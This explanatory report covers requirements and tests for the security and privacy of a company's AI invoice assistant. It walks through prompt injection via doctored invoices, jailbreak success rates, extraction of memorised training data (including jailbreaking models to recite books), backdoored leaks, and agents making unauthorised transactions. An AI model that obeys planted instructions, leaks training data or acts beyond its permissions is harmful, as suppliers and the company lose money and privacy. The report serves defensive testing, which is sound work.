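Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It isn't clear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes an employee with a valid account who gets an AI assistant to write a fraudulent letter.

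These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

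The invoice assistant is probably not high-risk, because preparing supplier payments isn't among the listed uses. If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, Article 15 would matter to it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no pass mark, even for high-risk systems. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare an attack success rate. Standards written for the Act will explain how to comply, and providers that follow them will be presumed to conform once the EU's Official Journal publishes them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Those standards were still to come in July 2026. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with the terms machine-learning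 researchers use.

*Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the law into yes-or-no checks. One is whether someone has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. Anyone can check that, but a provider could truthfully answer yes even if the system failed every test in the report.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the invoice assistant, because it covers any processing of personal data, including the name of a self-employed supplier on an invoice. It limits the data to what is needed for the purpose, and it requires security appropriate to the risk, with regular tests of whether the measures work. The company decides what is appropriate but must be able to show that it complies. A written requirement with a test result would help it do so.

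### What the standards add

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard with 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

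The company's duties under the standard depend on its role. An organisation that puts an AI system into its own infrastructure is a "system operator", and one that creates or adapts a model or system is a "developer". The company would be an operator if it bought the assistant ready-made, and also a developer if it trained the model further on old invoices. Operators must test a system before they deploy it. They must also rerun evaluations on released models they plan to use, so a vendor's test report isn't enough. The standard recommends independent testers but doesn't require them.

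One provision requires developers and operators to make sure AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". According to another, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls, so "withstand" can't mean that no attack succeeds. Under a third, operators are to choose controls based on cost and their own risk tolerance. The company therefore has to decide for itself how many successful attacks are too many.

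In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays", which are sets of security controls selected from its existing catalogue and adapted to particular uses of AI, including generative assistants and agents. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Both help an organisation choose what to protect and which controls to consider, but neither sets an acceptable attack success rate for an invoice assistant.

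OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is closer to a test plan because it phrases each requirement as something to verify. It sorts the requirements into three levels, so a company can demand more of a system that handles payments than of one that sorts photographs. A tester still has to decide how many attacks to try and how many successes to allow.

China's GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets pass marks for generative AI services offered to the public. Before release, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These two refusal limits work like a minimum true-positive rate and a maximum false-positive rate, so a model that refused everything would fail. But the tests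 cover prohibited content, and a model could pass them all and still follow a planted instruction to change an account number.

### What only a contract can cover

Laws and standards also leave a gap on the vendor's side. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, and found that none covers "service integrity" from the customer's perspective. This means that the vendor runs the model the customer is paying for and charges for it correctly. They define the first part with a formula:

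D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε for every input x in the workload

Here S is the service that actually answers, M\* is the model in the contract, D measures the difference between the outputs the two tend to produce, and ε is the largest difference the customer will accept. This is close to a testable requirement because it includes a measure and a threshold, but the customer would still have to choose D and ε and would need genuine outputs from M\* for comparison.

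A mid-sized company is unlikely to run that test every week. It can more easily use the contract to require the vendor to name the exact model version, give notice before changing it and keep the old version available while the company repeats its own tests. The contract can also limit how long the vendor may keep invoices and specify whether it may train on them.

### Why nobody can test "resist jailbreak attack"

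Karagjaur's thesis lists 24 coded security requirements, and every one begins with "resist". An organisation is meant to do a risk assessment, choose the requirements that apply to its system and look up suitable controls. The short wording is good enough for that purpose, but a tester couldn't tell from it what to do.

One such requirement is "Resist jailbreak attack". It doesn't specify what share of attacks the model must resist, how skilled the attacker is or how many attempts are made. In Karagjaur's trial, 70% of the applicable prompts still worked with the safety measure on. Most people would say the model failed, but the requirement sets no threshold for deciding that. Two testers could both follow the requirement and disagree, if one tried ten old prompts from a website and passed the model while the other spent a week attacking it and failed it.

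The Tartu group's later list is more specific. *Towards Secure AI-Driven Security Assessment* (Ekeh, Antipenko and Matulevicius, 2026) presents four security requirements from a longer list, which Ekeh uses to score coverage.

| Code | Wording | What a tester still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| SRQ1 | "Maintain and monitor training data and the ML model before data preprocessing" | What to monitor, how often, and which changes should raise an alarm |
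| SRQ4 | "Encrypt and protect ML model parameters from unauthorized access" | Who is authorised, and whether protection must continue while the model is running |
| SRQ10 | "Perform contextual analysis on user prompts or input data to detect malicious intent" | Which inputs, how many attacks the analysis must detect, and how many false alarms are acceptable |
| SRQ13 | "Verify AI artefacts (models, configurations, dependencies) before usage" | What to compare them with, and what happens if they don't match |

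SRQ4 and SRQ13 are fairly easy to complete, because a tester can inspect encryption settings or compare a file with an approved copy. SRQ10 is harder because it requires an activity rather than a result. A screen that analysed every invoice and never flagged one could arguably fulfil it. Because the requirement uses the word "or", a company could also screen what employees type, leave the invoices unchecked and still claim to have met it.

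### A requirement that the assistant can fail

A testable requirement names the asset, the attacker, the attacker's access and budget, the measure, the threshold and the evidence. To describe the attacker and their access, the company can use Zhou and colleagues' classes, which separate a user who can only send queries from a "content injector", who controls documents, emails or tool responses that the model will read. A jailbreak of the invoice assistant involves the first kind of attacker, so the company might rewrite the requirement like this.

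| Element | Entry for the jailbreak requirement |
|---|---|
| Asset | Suppliers' money and the company's good name |
| Attacker | An employee who wants a letter that falsely demands payment |
| Access | An ordinary staff account and knowledge of the standing instructions, but no way to change them |
| Budget | 50 messages for each of 60 different fraudulent letters |
| Measure | The share of the 60 letters that the assistant writes in usable form at least once |
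| Threshold | At most 3 of the 60 letters |
| Evidence | Full transcripts, the verdicts of two people using a written definition of "usable", and the versions of everything tested |

Whether the assistant passes can depend on what the company counts. Suppose each message has a 2% chance of producing a usable letter. If the company counted successful messages, the assistant would meet a 5% limit. But with 50 independent attempts at each letter, the employee would obtain about 64% of the letters, far over the limit. The company should count letters, because it cares about whether an employee can get the letter, however many attempts that takes.

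The threshold applies to a sample, so the result depends partly on chance. An assistant whose true rate was exactly 5% would fail this test about 35% of the time, and one whose true rate was 10% would pass about 14% of the time. These figures assume that the 60 letters are independent. A larger and more varied set would reduce both kinds of error, but it would take more work, since two people have to read the results.

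### Five requirements for the invoice assistant

The company could use the same method for its other requirements. The table leaves out some detail, which would go in the test plan. The pass marks are illustrative, and none comes from the source named beside it.

| Requirement | Source | Test | Pass mark (illustrative) | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an email or attachment can't change the account number in a payment | The company's risk appetite; ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks | Testers who know the defences send 1,500 doctored invoices and compare the payment queue with the register | No wrong account number | Head of finance |
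| The input screen flags planted instructions in invoices and register entries | SRQ10, from Ekeh and colleagues | Testers score copies of past invoices and register entries, with and without planted instructions | At least 80% of each kind of attack flagged, and at most 1% of 3,000 harmless texts | Security manager |
| Employees can't use the assistant to obtain personal data from files they aren't allowed to open | GDPR; the company's data classification | Testers plant invented health details in restricted files, then ask for them in 300 ways from an ordinary account | No disclosure | Head of personnel |
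| The assistant runs only on approved model files, settings and software | SRQ13; ETSI's provision on hashes | Testers compare every file with the approved list, then substitute an altered file of each type | All files match, and the assistant never starts with an altered one | IT operations manager |
| Incoming email can't run up a large bill | The vendor contract, which charges by use | Testers send 2,000 invoices, some of them very long, to a test copy in one day | Cost below €200, and genuine invoices processed within one working day | Contract manager |

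The owner is accountable for the requirement and can get money or staff to fix a failure. Someone else should run the test, since an owner with a deadline has a reason to choose easy attacks. The company's data protection officer, if it has one, should advise on the personal-data requirement but not own it. GDPR gives that officer the job of monitoring compliance, which would be awkward if the officer were also accountable for the result.

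The fourth requirement relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. ETSI requires developers to publish them for any model components they share, so that others can verify the files are authentic. If the company uses the model through the vendor's interface, it has no model files to check and has to rely on the version named in the contract. It can still check its own settings and software.

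The second requirement may be too strict for attacks worded as polite notices of new bank details. The company would then have to find a better screen, lower the threshold for that kind of attack and record why, or drop the requirement and rely on the first one, which can be met even if the screen fails.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Numerical limits in security requirements are often arbitrary. Nobody can explain why 1% is acceptable and 1.1% isn't, and a precise number can look scientific even when someone simply picked it in a meeting. Leaving out the number doesn't avoid the problem. If the law or the contract only calls for "appropriate" security, the assessor still has to decide whether three successful attacks are too many, and may decide differently for a system that management favours.

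The company can sometimes derive a threshold from its risk appetite. Suppose it will accept an average loss of €2,000 a year from misdirected payments, expects 50 attempts a year and would lose €20,000 each time one succeeded. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then:

50 × p × €20,000 ≤ €2,000, so p ≤ 0.2%

By the 3/n rule of thumb, the company would need about 1,500 independent attacks with no success to show a rate that low, which is why the table lists 1,500 doctored invoices.

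The estimate of 50 attempts is still a guess, but someone can now dispute it. The head of finance might point out that the mailbox received 500 fraudulent invoices last year. The limit would then drop to 0.02%, and the test would need about 15,000 doctored invoices. Writing that many distinct attacks is hardly practical, so the company would do better to inspect the payment software and confirm that it never uses an account number from the model.

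A recorded threshold is of little use if people choose it after seeing the results. The owner should therefore sign and date it before the test, and anyone who changes it later should give a reason and keep the old threshold on record. The company might reasonably tighten a threshold after a real attack, or loosen one that blocks too many honest suppliers. ETSI recommends new security tests after any major update to an AI system, which is also a natural time to reconsider the thresholds. In an announcement about a separate specification, ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing.

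A harder problem is that people work towards whatever the test measures. The fifth requirement limits the cost of one day's email to €200, so an attacker who runs up €190 every day would stay within it and cost the company €5,700 in a 30-day month. Lowering the daily limit enough to prevent this would also restrict busy days. But because the requirement is written down, the contract manager can spot the gap when the first monthly bill arrives and add a monthly limit.

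## How is a model tested for leaks of personal or confidential data before release?

Suppose the company trains its invoice assistant further on 40,000 past invoices to improve how it reads suppliers' layouts. One supplier is a self-employed translator. The assistant could leak private information about her in three ways. It could output her phone number because it memorised it in training. It could copy the number from its context, which is everything the software puts in the prompt, such as retrieved files or, after a mistake, another user's data. Or it could infer from a gap in her invoices that she was ill last spring, which no document records.

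These leaks need separate tests, because a control that stops one may not stop another. Even if the company bars the assistant from opening the translator's file, her number may still be in the weights. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) also separates memorised data from improper disclosure during use, and reports that a model's privacy scores are largely unrelated to its other scores.

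Context leaks are the easiest to test, because the tester controls the context. Under the company's requirement on personal data, testers already plant invented details in restricted files. They should also plant them in the standing instructions, and enter a made-up fact from one account, then try to obtain it from another. Searching the answers only for the exact text can miss leaks, since "just under €50" can give away a price of €49.80. If the assistant fails, the company should usually change what the software puts in the prompt, because a model can't leak a file from its context if the file was never there.

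### Was this invoice in the training data?

Membership inference tests for memorisation without getting the model to reproduce its training data. It uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token given the tokens before it. Loss tends to be lower on texts the model trained on.

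A low loss proves little by itself, because any model can predict a standard payment reminder. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, therefore compares each record with itself:

1. The tester trains many reference models like the target, each on a random half of a pool of records, so that about half of them have trained on the invoice in question.
2. The tester measures the invoice's loss in every reference model, which gives one distribution for models that trained on it and another for models that didn't.
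3. The tester measures the invoice's loss in the target model and works out how likely that loss is under each distribution.
4. If the ratio of the two likelihoods is above a threshold, the tester classifies the invoice as a member of the training data.

Suppose the loss averages 1.8 in models trained on the invoice and 2.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. A loss of 1.8 in the target model is then about seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4) if the invoice was in its training data as if it was not.

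Researchers often summarise such attacks with the AUC, which here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Because the AUC is an average, it can be low even when some people are highly exposed. If an attack identifies 5% of members with near certainty and can only guess about the rest, its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be about 5%, fifty times what guessing would achieve. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit involving medical images in which the attack barely beat chance overall but could infer membership almost perfectly for some patients, disproportionately those from under-represented groups.

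A low FPR also matters because most records an attacker tries won't be members, so false positives can outnumber true positives, as they do in screening for rare attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision falls well below the near-perfect levels reported earlier when members are rare and the model generalises well. An auditor can still use LiRA's scores to rank which records to examine first.

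### How well does it work on language models?

The largest test so far is by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over a large dataset, LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. More passes made the attack stronger, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

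That should concern the company because developers often fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) with several passes over a small dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models much more vulnerable. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, may reduce the risk.

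A record can be identifiable as training data and still be hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. An attacker would have needed over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce even the most extractable of those 713.

### Differential privacy and what an audit can prove

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models:

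P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including the translator's invoice can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, compared with about 148 times at ε = 5. The limit also allows a small extra probability, δ, often around one in 100,000.

Developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples. Before each adjustment, DP-SGD clips each example's contribution, shrinking it if it exceeds a set size, and adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits how much one invoice can change the weights, and the noise hides its remaining effect.

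A tester can use membership inference to check the claimed ε. Let D contain the translator's invoice and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". Then P(M(D) ∈ S) is the attack's TPR and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is its FPR, so:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack reaches a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1% and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. A developer who had promised ε = 1 must have made a mistake, because ε = 1 allows a TPR of at most 0.27% at this FPR.

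A weak attack gives a low bound whatever the true ε is, so an audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it. The measured rates are also uncertain. If the 5% and 0.1% came from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the tester saw only one false positive, and the bound at 95% confidence falls to about 1.9. Even this figure assumes the records are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one training run.

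The same definition limits extraction. If an attacker would guess a secret with probability κ from a model never trained on it, training on it can raise that probability to at most e^ε × κ + δ. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most about one in 6,300. For a secret with a hundred likely values, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it provides no guarantee. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, 2026) proves that differential privacy controls extraction only for secrets whose guessability is below a threshold.

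The guarantee also covers only a single record, and the translator has sent 48 invoices, one a month for four years. The standard calculation multiplies ε by 48 to cover them all, so an ε of 5 becomes 240, which gives no meaningful protection. The company could treat all of a supplier's invoices as one record, but it would have to add much more noise to keep the same ε.

### Extraction tests

In the usual extraction test, the tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 word for word. Shorter passages are misleading, because a capable model can complete many common phrases that weren't in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the model OLMo 2 on Wikipedia articles. It reproduced ten-token endings from articles outside its training data about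 24% as often as those from articles in its training data.

Cooper and colleagues therefore compare every candidate with similar texts that the model can't have trained on. If N is the number of these controls and k of them score at least as high as the candidate, then:

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high, p is 0.001, which is good evidence of memorisation. For the translator's email address, the controls would be addresses of similar suppliers that the company kept out of training. If the model completes those just as often, it is probably guessing addresses from names.

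The strongest result on commercial products comes from *Extracting books from production language models*, in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models a short opening passage from a book and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced. Only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words counted. For the first Harry Potter book, the researchers recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak the Claude and GPT models first, but not the other two.

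These figures show that in 2025, safeguards did not reliably stop commercial models from reproducing memorised text. Most of the experiments, which covered thirteen books, recovered 10% or less, and the figures don't rank the models because the settings differed. They also don't give a leak rate for personal data, because famous books probably appear many times in training data and most people's phone numbers don't.

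### Planted records

Testers often don't know which secrets a model has memorised, so they add invented records, called canaries, to the training data and later try to recover them. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data for fine-tuning four small models, with each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before the address or number and checked whether the right one appeared in the answer.

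Details were much more likely to leak when they were repeated more often. Llama 3.2 leaked 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. The table shows the lowest number of repetitions tested at which at least half the details leaked.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
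| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma (1B) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

VaultGemma's developers originally trained it with differential privacy, but that didn't protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times could still be extracted. Clipping alone reduced extraction from some models, but it increased Gemma 3's extraction rate at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

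Noor and colleagues recovered nothing from models trained with DP-SGD, either in 9,600 tests or when they sampled ten answers for each detail. This is better than the formal guarantee, which provides almost no protection for a number that appears 50 times. The result therefore depends on the attacks they tried and on their use of models with one or two billion parameters.

The protection lowered Llama's F1 score from 0.989 to 0.789 on picking personal details out of a text, a task much like reading invoices. The team used the same learning rate with and without the noise, so better tuning might recover some of the loss.

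Noor and colleagues also tested whether membership scores could predict which details would be extracted. One recent attack had separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96 on several models, but its AUC for predicting extraction was 0.544, close to chance. A company that wants to know whether a model will reveal phone numbers therefore has to try to extract them.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

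Data-protection law applies to a model that contains personal data, so some developers would like to call their models anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, set out a test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, for example by analysing its weights
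- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessor has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. A model for internal use may therefore need less testing than one that anybody can download. A model built to supply personal data from its training can't be anonymous, so the company couldn't claim anonymity if it had trained the assistant to answer questions about suppliers from memory.

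Authorities will examine the evidence behind a claim. The EDPB lists tests for membership inference, recitation of training data and several kinds of reconstruction. It also expects records of who ran the tests, how they ran them and what the results were, as well as the threat model and any advice from the data protection officer. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack.

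The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft from July 2026, and the public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. If any of these is possible, the assessor has to analyse the data further, but it may still turn out to be anonymous. The draft also recommends repeating the assessment from time to time, because attacks improve and more outside data becomes available.

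The draft is most useful for inferred facts, which are otherwise hard to test. One of its methods compares what someone can infer from two versions of the data, one without the person's records. For the assistant, the company could train a second model without the translator's invoices and query both about whether she was ill last spring. If only the first model's answer is right, the inference depends on her data. If both output that translators are often short of work in spring, the answer is based on a general pattern. It could still harm her if someone acted on it, but it doesn't show that the model contains her data.

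### Testing the invoice assistant

The company should first count how often each personal detail appears in the 40,000 invoices. The translator's phone number is on 48 of them, which is close to the highest repetition that Noor and colleagues tested. At that highest level, every model they trained without added noise leaked heavily.

Before training, the company sets aside about 5,000 invoices for comparison. It should choose suppliers at random and hold out all their invoices. If it held out only the newest invoices, an attack could seem to work by recognising recent dates and prices. If it held out some of the translator's invoices and trained on the rest, her details would appear in both groups, and the comparison would hide the leak.

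The company then invents 300 suppliers with random ten-digit account numbers and adds their invoices to the training data. Sixty suppliers appear once, and further groups of sixty appear 5, 10, 20 and 50 times. Nobody could guess such an account number, so a single correct answer proves memorisation. The invented suppliers must stay out of the live register, or the assistant might prepare a payment to one. Their invoices should stay in the released model's training data, because retraining without them would produce a different model from the one the company tested.

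After training, the tester disconnects the register and the file search, so that anything the assistant reveals must come from its weights. The tester gives the assistant the start of each canary invoice and asks for the account number, at least ten times and in several wordings. The tester then does the same for the real phone numbers and email addresses, using those of the held-out suppliers as controls. The company may not have the budget for the dozens of reference models used in membership inference. A weaker attack that takes less computation measures how much more fine-tuning lowered the loss on invoices in the training set than on the held-out ones.

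If the tester recovers none of the sixty canaries at each level, the true recovery rate for any one level could still be as high as 5%, by the 3/n rule. The model may also retain training data in a form the test can't detect. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites findings that information can remain recoverable even when exact reproduction is blocked, and that word-for-word memorisation doesn't necessarily predict what a model will reveal in response to ordinary questions. The tester should therefore also ask plainly for the translator's number, as a curious colleague would.

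A deliberately hidden leak is harder to find. Che built models that released a secret word for word in response to one reserved prompt, and commonly used audits did not detect the leak. The company is unlikely to create such a leak by accident, but the result is relevant if someone else does the fine-tuning.

### After a failed test

Deleting the translator's invoices from the training set doesn't remove her number from a model that has already trained on them, so the company has to go back to the original model and fine-tune it again on the corrected data. Some developers instead try to make the finished model forget a record, which is called "unlearning", but Che found that the checks on unlearning miss the same things as the audits.

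The best correction for this assistant is probably to replace every real name, phone number and account number in the training invoices with a different invented one each time. The assistant only needs to learn where an account number appears on the page, because the payment software takes the number itself from the register. Even with names replaced, a line such as "translation for the Tallinn murder trial" may identify the translator.

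If the company can't remove the sensitive content, it can retrain the assistant with DP-SGD and check whether it still reads invoices well enough. A drop in F1 like Llama's would probably make the assistant useless for payments. A larger model, more data or a higher ε might reduce the drop, but the company would have to repeat the leak tests after each change.

The company can also keep the model and restrict who uses it. If only the three accountants who already have access to every invoice can query the assistant, they learn nothing new when it recites a phone number from one. The company would then treat the model file as personal data, with the same limits on copying and storage as the invoices. A filter that blocks any phone number not found in the current invoice would help prevent leaks through queries, but would not protect against someone who takes the model file. The company should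 not rely on a contract that forbids users to extract data, since the EDPB accepts such terms only as a complement to technical measures.

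## How are a model's resistance to attack and its files checked before release?

A model that leaks none of its training data may still follow a fraudster's instructions, so the company should attack a copy of the whole assistant before release. It should also check the model's files, because a good test result is worth little if the assistant later runs on different files or the files contain something harmful that the test didn't trigger.

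### Attacking a copy of the assistant

The copy has the same model, standing instructions, input screen and permissions as the real assistant, but its register contains invented suppliers and its payment software is not connected to the bank. Testing the model alone would leave out the controls that might stop an attack and the tools that make one harmful.

The testers start with harmless tasks that have known correct results, such as processing an invoice that should lead to a payment of €1,240 to the account on file. They then choose attack goals, such as a payment to another account, a price list in an outgoing email or a processing cost ten times the usual. For each combination of task and goal, they plant instructions in the invoice and allow the attacker a set number of attempts.

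A short program can judge whether an attack worked by comparing the payment queue and the outbox with what they should contain. If the attack aimed to produce something like a threatening letter, a person has to judge the result, or a second language model can judge it while a person spot-checks its verdicts.

Sixty tasks and five goals make 300 combinations, and trying each one ten times makes 3,000 attempts. If 45 attempts succeed, spread over 18 combinations, the attack success rate is 1.5% per attempt (45 / 3,000) but 6% within ten attempts (18 / 300). Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one a report gives.

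It also has to give the success rate on honest tasks. The invented results below show why.

| Version of the assistant | Honest tasks completed, no attack | Honest tasks completed during an attack | Attacks that succeed within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 95% | 70% | 24% |
| Input screen | 93% | 81% | 6% |
| Stops whenever an invoice mentions a bank account | 8% | 8% | 0% |

The last version has a perfect attack result but is useless, because nearly every invoice mentions a bank account. The middle column matters because an attack can fail to achieve its goal and still do damage, for example by leaving a genuine invoice unpaid.

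The testers should also look for wrong payments in the runs without an attack, or they may blame attackers for the assistant's own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions gave agents many chances to go wrong. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, but 4.3% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The same policy cut the older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. A few paragraphs of standing instructions can change the result this much, which is another reason to test them together with the model.

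### What tests of current models have found

Developers publish many of their attack tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's injection tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged over single queries, up from 96.23%. It also withstood 99.99% of user attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

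Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks from its prompt-injection arena on the same model. The attacks covered coding, tool use and operating a computer, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Failures fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's own test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks, probably because Astra had been trained against GPT-Red, which made the internal attacks more familiar. A company choosing a model should give more weight to the outside test, even though its attacks date from early 2026, before Astra's release, and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

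Results for Anthropic's models vary even more with the setting. VentureBeat took figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and Digital Applied (2026) took one from the card for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
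| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 4.6 appeared immune to attack in the coding test, but when it worked through a computer screen, a persistent attacker usually succeeded, even with safeguards on. The setting also mattered for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The invoice assistant gets most of its text from outside, so the higher rates are the relevant ones.

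Newer models usually resist attacks better, but not always. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when both November models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A company that wants a newer version because it reads invoices better should repeat its attack tests before switching.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the separate classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio had received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and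 delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

Every version with its full safeguards refused those requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault. The fault still mattered because the model's own refusals are the remaining defence if someone gets past the classifiers. The invoice company can use the same method by attacking its assistant once with the input screen on and once with it off. The tests covered misuse in biology, so they don't show whether a model resists instructions planted in an invoice.

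### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The rates in the last column of the table aren't enough to show that Fable 5 is safer than GPT-6 Astra, because such a rate can be defined in more than one way. Digital Applied gives Fable 5's rate as 0.41% with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of success (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰). If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the attacker would almost always fail. A buyer would have to find out which definition the developer used before relying on the figure.

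A model's name may not identify what the testers attacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website than through the programming interface, because the website adds safety instructions. A company that builds on the interface has to write its own. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

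The choice of attacks can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Attacker models wrote the prompts for the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card to get past earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. A new model could score higher simply because it fails on different prompts. OpenAI guards against one form of this problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it kept out of training.

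In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. To compare that result with Astra's 8.5%, a buyer would need both models to be tested with the same attacks, number of attempts, tools and safeguards. The buyer can do this by running both models in its own test copy. This takes more work than reading two system cards, but it also tests the models with the company's own invoices and permissions.

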